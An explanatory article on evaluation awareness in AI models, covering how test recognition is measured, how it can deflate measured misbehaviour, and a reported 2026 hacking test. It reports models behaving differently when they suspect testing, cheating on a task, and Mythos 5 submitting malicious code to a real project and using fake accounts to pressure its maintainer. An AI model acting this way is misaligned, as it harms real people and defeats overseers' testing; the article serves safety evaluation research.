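Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. Another language model often does the counting, so the result depends on the instructions that model is given. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" as well as comments about being in a sandbox. Stricter instructions would produce a lower figure from the same transcripts. The count also misses any recognition that the tested model doesn't write down.

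Researchers can also ask the model what a task was for. This can reveal recognition that never appeared in the reasoning, but the question may suggest a test to the model. The two methods can give very different results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. While working on the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the tasks were for, it identified an alignment test in 45%.

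A model's internal activity provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes, which are trained to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using a weighted sum of a model's internal signals. In all six models studied, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it had a more than 70% chance of ranking a random test prompt above a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. But if test prompts are tidier than ordinary ones, a probe may detect only the tidiness. It can also detect a difference that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

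Anthropic's recent internal measure requires more than recognition of a test. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator examines each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The measure therefore leaves out recognition with no visible effect, and it relies on the judge to decide what caused the choice.

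Models can also mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though that work was real.

### A series with changing measures

Anthropic's reports and outside research provide a series for Claude models from 2025 to November 2026, but the measures changed along the way.

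| Model | Released | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Answers about test transcripts | Often identified an alignment test and its purpose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Ability to recognize tests | Far better than earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Remarks about testing | Better (lower) than Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Remarks about testing | About 30% more than Opus 4.6 |
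| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Internal signs that it considered a test possible | About 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Remarks about testing | Significantly more than earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 32% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Same as Opus 5 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Same as Opus 5 | 36% |
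| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Same as Opus 5 | 43% |

The early entries come from two sources. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites the research on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes Anthropic's findings on Sonnet 4.5. Neither gives a percentage that we could compare with later ones.

Models' remarks about testing became less frequent and then more frequent, but neither change is good evidence of how often models recognise tests. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, so its lower rate of remarks was misleading. The increase for Mythos Preview was relative, comparable to a rise from 10 remarks to 13. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase more to extra refusals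 and new ways of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

Mowshowitz predicted in February that later Opus models would recognize tests more often but mention them less. The second part didn't hold for at least one smaller model. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than its predecessors.

Only the last four results, which cheema takes from the report on Mythos 5.2, use the same scale. They rose by 11 percentage points in about four months, and seven of those points came with the latest model. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable because it counts all transcripts in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while the later figures count only those in which this also affected a choice.

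### How recognition can lower the score

A simple example shows why such changes matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes as real and 1% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a share *r* of the runs, then

measured misbehavior = *r* × 1% + (1 − *r*) × 10%.

| Runs recognized as tests | Measured misbehavior | Misbehavior when the model thinks the situation is real |
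|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 10% |

As the share of tests a model recognises rises from 10% to 80%, its measured misbehaviour falls by more than two thirds, though it would treat real users no better. A developer could easily mistake the drop for the result of better safety training.

Better training could produce the same score. If the model still recognised 10% of the tests and misbehaved in 1% of those, but misbehaved in only 3% of the runs it took as real, the measured rate would be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 3% = 2.8%. Two models with the same safety score could therefore differ more than threefold in how often they misbehave with real users.

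Each ten-point rise in recognition lowers the measured rate by only 0.9 points. A single drop of that size would be hard to detect, because in a test with 300 runs the margin of error around a rate of 5.5% is about 2.6 points. Several drops together would look like steady progress.

An evaluator could try to correct for this by counting only the runs that the model took as real. With 80% recognition, those would be 20 runs in every 100, and the misbehavior rate among them would still be 10%. But the evaluator has to know which runs they are. Suppose the model mentions the test in only half of the runs in which it recognizes one. Then 60 runs in every 100 contain no mention of a test, and the model silently recognized 40 of them. The misbehavior rate among those 60 is

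(40 × 1% + 20 × 10%) ÷ 60 = 4%.

The correction would help a little, but the evaluator would still underestimate the real rate by more than half.

### The July 2026 hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, ran into this problem while investigating one of its own tests. In July 2026 it challenged AI agents to hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking off.

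UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

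Mythos 5 was in a test, but it wrongly described the maintainer as part of the test. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers didn't yet know to what extent the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so the model couldn't reach the real internet.

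After about four clarifications that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it went on attacking. With all 16 clarifications in place, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three runs out of 25.

A belief that nobody was real therefore doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5 attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favored conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it took a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent. As an attack went on, the model also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although most of what it had observed suggested otherwise. When a model says that a situation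 is simulated, it may therefore be excusing its actions rather than reporting something it has recognized.

### Better conduct or better recognition?

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios in which an agent had failed to solve a hacking challenge and might turn to an outside target. The table shows how often the Claude models tried to deliver malicious code to that target.

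| Model | Released | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 300 | 0% |

Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its working text in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have lowered its figure. Even so, the fall after Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance.

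Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's analysis, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and calls its use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in later models.

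The newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and were better at identifying one when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

The formula from the example gives a rough estimate of how often the models would have to recognize the test for recognition alone to explain the improvement. Suppose Mythos 5 recognized only the 2% of runs in which it raised the possibility of an alignment test, and never attacked in those. It would then have attacked in about 61% of the rest. If Mythos 5.1 were just as likely to attack when it thought the situation was real, it would need to have recognized the test in over 99% of its runs to bring the measured rate down to 0.3%. Opus 5 would need to have recognized it in about 98%. Recognition can therefore explain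 the whole improvement only if these two models recognized the test in almost every run, including runs where they never mentioned it. A combination of better conduct and better recognition requires less extreme assumptions.

Recognition also doesn't always prevent an attack. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs overall and, when asked, identified the purpose of the test in 45% of answers. Even if it attacked in all of the other 55% of runs, it must also have attacked in some of the 45%.

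The models' stated reasons are some evidence of better conduct. When Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 held back, their reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might also write about harm.

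In the replay of the original run, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack that Mythos 5 had already begun, although they hardly ever attacked in the new scenarios. Opus 5.5 attacked in neither experiment. After reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues thought it might have improved partly because it was more aware that it could be in an alignment test.

Awareness of a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that treats its environment as fake may attack where it otherwise wouldn't. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the new scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But Astra also stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026)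 still treats the behavior as concerning, because Astra often attacked when it was very unsure whether its targets were real.

### Changing what the model believes

To separate a model's behaviour from its recognition of a test, researchers can keep the task the same and change whether the model thinks it is being tested. peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. In some runs, the instructions began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

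| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The added line made little difference to cheating in version 5.1 but cut it by almost four fifths in version 5.2.

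The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used one task and one added line, chosen because that change had been the most revealing in earlier work. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave, which isn't quite the same as making the model aware of a test. But Fable 5.2 may have recognized some of the runs without the line as tests, in which case the experiment understates the effect of recognition.

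Other research casts doubt on how much recognition matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that stating that they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. If so, a developer can't conclude that its safety scores have become misleading just because its models mention testing more often.

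Simply comparing runs with and without such remarks can't show whether suspicion changes a model's behavior either. An absurdly extreme scenario might make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, even if the suspicion doesn't cause the refusal. Changing the model's internal activity is a more direct method. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work when researchers already know that a model behaves differently in tests, but the result is harder to check when they don't know how the model behaves outside tests.

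The results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 fit the sceptical view, since it made little difference whether the models were told that a situation was real or that it was a test. Fable 5.2 may be an exception, which is a reason to repeat these experiments with each new model.

For now, cheema's main complaint about the report on Mythos 5.2 is that Anthropic says how common recognition is but offers little or no estimate of how it changes behavior. The size of that effect matters a great deal. If recognition makes no difference, a rate of 43% doesn't distort the score at all. If it cuts misbehavior as sharply as in peralice's experiment, from 34% to 7%, the measured rate would be

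0.43 × (7 ÷ 34) + 0.57 = 0.66

of the rate when the model thinks the situation is real. Misbehavior would then be about one and a half times as common as the test suggests. This is only an illustration, because the 43% and the cheating rates come from different tests.

### Who can see the problem

Tests of conduct still show how models behave in those tests, but they have probably lost some validity as evidence of how new models behave with real users. Nobody has measured how much. The loss seems to have been partly gradual. Anthropic's internal measure rose by only a few points between some releases, but the effect of peralice's added line appeared within ten weeks, between Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

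Specialists noticed early that models could recognise tests. Anthropic reported the problem with Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and has since investigated evaluation awareness separately in its reports on new models. In May 2026 it mentioned "some concerning hints" in Opus 4.8, and in August its *Risk Report* (2026) listed among the limitations of its risk assessment the possibility that awareness was more common than the company believed. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident because the model was too aware of the simulation for the researchers to trust the results.

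Someone who saw only the safety scores couldn't tell that the test had lost validity, even if they remembered earlier scores. In the worked example, a person who remembered the old score of 9.1% would be more impressed by the new 2.8% than a newcomer would. An unchanged test is usually a good basis for comparison, but here it would produce a false trend because the models' recognition of the test changed. A shifting baseline therefore isn't needed to explain why the loss of validity is hard to see.

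Outsiders depend on developers for the missing information, because reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model. Anthropic publishes a rate of test recognition, but cheema found the wording confusing and the disclosure incomplete. It would be more useful to publish separate misbehaviour rates for runs with and without signs of recognition, along with the results of experiments that change what the model believes.
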